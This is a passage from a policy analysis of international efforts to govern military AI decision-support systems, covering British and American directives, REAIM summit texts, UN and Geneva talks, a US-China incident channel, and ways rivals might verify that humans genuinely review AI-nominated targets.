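Britain has put its rules for military AI into a directive, which is firmer than the American memo on responsible AI. The Ministry of Defence issued the directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including decision-support software as well as weapons, from development into use. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its AI, so a legislator who wants to know why a project went ahead has someone to ask. A similar rule at the Pentagon would address Representative Don Bacon's complaint, made at a May 2025 hearing, that it has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

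But the ministry wrote the directive, can change it without a vote in Parliament, and appoints the officers. The officers also work for the organisations whose projects they oversee, and those organisations are under pressure to deliver faster targeting. Members of Parliament could find out how independent the officers are by asking how many projects they have delayed or stopped, and what happened to those projects afterwards.

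## What rival states can agree and check

Members of Parliament can question British officers about their AI projects, but they can't question Russian officers. A state needs an agreement with a rival to have any say over how that rival reviews its targets. Such an agreement can weaken the pressure to delegate decisions to AI only if it covers decision-support systems, the rivals have joined it, and each could detect the other's violations. No agreement so far meets all three conditions.

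| Agreement | Does it cover decision support? | Who has joined? | Could a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | 54 states by March 2024 | Hardly |
| Summit text, 2026 | Yes | 45 states, without the US, China or Russia | Hardly |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | In general terms | 167 states voted for it, the US and Russia against | It only arranged talks |
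| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Apparently not | 128 states, which decide by consensus | No new rules yet |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Only on nuclear use | Both | Hardly |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Unclear | Both | Only if the rival hears of the incident some other way |

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Its ten measures are not legally binding. Two Pentagon officials, one of whom helped develop the declaration, explain in a commentary that its term "military AI capabilities" includes decision-support systems as well as weapons (Steene and Jenks, 2023).

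Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use or approve these systems, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Governments' naming of the problem is encouraging, but the clause relies on training alone. A command could send its reviewers on a week's course, then give them ten seconds per file, and still comply. Steene and Jenks expect reviewers who understand a system to trust it less blindly. The West Point experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

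Paragraph F asks states to make the development of their systems auditable, but only by their own defence personnel. States also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate, so its rivals learn only what it chooses to publish.

By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration and were planning three working groups, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The work stopped after the American administration changed in 2025, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports.

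The meeting in The Hague was also the first of three REAIM summits, each of which produced a voluntary text. The latest text, *Pathways to Action*, came from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, and has the most practical detail. In it, governments agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. They also recommended audit trails, incident reporting and digital forensics, which investigators would need to find out whether anyone had opened a target's file.

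Fewer states signed this text than the earlier ones. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsements in 2023, including the United States and China. More than 60 states endorsed the 2024 text, but China did not, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, not including the United States or China, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

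The later *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 signatories. They include Ukraine but not Russia, and Pakistan but not India. Greece and Turkey both signed, but they are NATO allies as well as rivals. The promises are therefore mostly between states that don't expect to fight each other.

Some delegates blamed the low number of signatures on strained relations between the United States and Europe. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, a text that set minimum review times would attract even fewer signatures.

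### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. But the resolution only arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

In a second resolution, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. The United States, Britain and France voted no, although all three had already promised to keep humans in control of their own nuclear weapons. Their votes more likely reflect a dislike of instructions from the Assembly than a plan to automate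 a launch.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2021 Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

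Pressure for rules had grown by the next review conference, in November 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that government experts had agreed in September on a text that defines these weapons. In October, 163 states voted at the General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The five states that voted against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

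The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

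Even a binding treaty might not cover the software used in a headquarters. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons at issue as ones that attack without anyone having to approve the strike. By that definition, the talks don't cover a system like Maven or Lavender as long as an officer approves each target, however quickly. A treaty that used this definition could encourage rubber-stamping, because a state could make a banned drone legal by adding an operator who approves every attack within two seconds. The drafters could close that gap by defining approval, for example as a decision by someone who has time to refuse and has seen evidence from outside the system.

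### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

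The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which could also cover software that interprets warning data. On either reading, neither government can see what happens in the other's warning centres. Still, the statement showed that China would agree with one rival on a principle close to the one it had refused to endorse at a summit two months earlier.

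In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official versions. The White House calls these "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and Beijing calls them "AI incidents".

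The channel was still being set up in November, judging from a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Rival states also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Other experts mentioned damage to nuclear command systems and an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, but none of the experts gave the example of an AI system identifying the wrong target.

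The false report about the Chinese ship shows why that matters. An analyst asked a chatbot a question and believed the answer; no program escaped its controls. If American personnel had boarded the ship, quickly admitting to Beijing that the intelligence was wrong might have calmed the crisis. But under a definition limited to malfunctioning AI, nobody would have had to admit the error. A definition based on the harm or danger to the other country would cover this case.

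### Why some states refuse binding rules

The United States explained its vote against the 2025 military-AI resolution by warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over an important technology and over American forces. It added that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution arranged a few days of discussion, so these objections exaggerate what it did. They make more sense as a worry about where the discussion might lead.

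China is reluctant for a different reason. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". A country that is behind but thinks it can catch up has some reason to suspect limits proposed by the country ahead, since they may preserve that country's lead.

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. The Netherlands signed despite this concern. The fear is reasonable when nobody can detect cheating, because the rule then restrains only the states that obey it. States therefore have good reason not to rely on a rival's promise about review times, though a state's own review may still be worth keeping for the errors it catches.

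### Why review is harder to check than missiles

A missile silo takes months or years to build, and satellites can photograph it. If a state starts digging, its rivals have time to protest or respond before the missile is ready. Inspectors can also count launchers without learning what they are aimed at.

Human review consists of software settings, staffing and habits. A camera above a headquarters can't show whether an officer must approve each nomination or whether the software proceeds when he does nothing. Inspectors might watch reviewers spend 20 minutes on each file on Monday, and on Tuesday the commander could order the reviewers to take one minute, without building or moving anything. Reviewers may also work more carefully while the inspectors are there.

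The best evidence that officers review AI output well is also the most secret. An enemy would learn what the sensors can see from a log of the images an officer opened, and might learn which decoys work from a published error rate.

Outsiders can still calculate the most time that reviewers could have spent on each strike. Suppose a state declares that it keeps 20 review teams on duty day and night, and then carries out 1,000 strikes in a day. Those teams had a total of 28,800 minutes, so they can't have averaged more than about 29 minutes per strike. If they also rejected 1,000 nominated targets, the limit falls to about 14 minutes per target. The method catches only gross breaches, and it fails on the first day of a war, when most targets may come from files that reviewers approved months earlier. The state could also lie about how many teams are on duty.

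### Partial remedies

Whether assurance helps depends on the kind of rivalry. In the two-state game, some states would keep review if they expected their rival to keep it too, so they need assurance that it will. Others do better by delegating no matter what the rival does, so even perfect assurance won't change their choice.

Rival states can reassure each other by exchanging doctrine. The governments in A Coruña recommended sharing national policies and oversight arrangements, and exploring visits to each other's facilities. Suppose a state needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will keep human review, but is only 40 percent confident. The rival then publishes its staffing rules and lets visitors see the trained reviewers. If a state that means to keep review is twice as likely to do this as one that doesn't, the estimate rises to 57 percent, which is enough. A speech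 that both kinds of state are equally likely to give would leave the estimate at 40 percent.

Incident notices mainly prevent a mistake from starting a war, and they can do that in either kind of rivalry. They do less to limit delegation, and could slightly encourage it, because errors seem less serious when a phone call can limit the damage. The channel is still worth having, but a notice should include what the reviewers checked, so that the call doesn't become a routine apology.

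Shared test methods can help even where assurance fails, because they can show a state its own errors. An army that wrongly believes delegation does little harm may keep human review after a proper test shows otherwise. Two rivals could exchange a procedure for seeded-error tests that use invented images, and keep their results secret. The exchange Bessent described covers models before release, so it would have to expand to include the people who review their output. A test might also show that the software makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers, which would give a state a better reason to delegate.

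A state that expected to open its logs after an incident would face more embarrassment for its errors, which could make careful review worthwhile even if it would otherwise delegate decisions to AI. Each day, the state could give a neutral country a cryptographic hash of its log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a strike went wrong, the state would release the relevant pages, and the neutral country could check them against the code. The check would prove only that nobody changed the log afterwards, not that the entries were true. The larger obstacle is that states may be unwilling to open their logs, given that the Pentagon hasn't released its findings on the Minab school even to Congress.

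Longer warning times reduce the advantage of speed. If two neighbours each move their launchers back 500 kilometres, a cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about 28 minutes longer to arrive, and a ballistic missile averaging 2 kilometres a second takes about four minutes longer. Each side then loses less by keeping a person in the decision, and if the advantage of speed shrinks enough, human review becomes the better choice even for a state that expects its rival to delegate. Satellites can also photograph the launchers' positions, so this remedy is the easiest to verify. But it can't do much for Seoul, which is too close to North Korea, and armies already at war won't pull back. Distance also doesn't give reviewers more time for each target when the attacker has chosen to hit a thousand buildings in a day.
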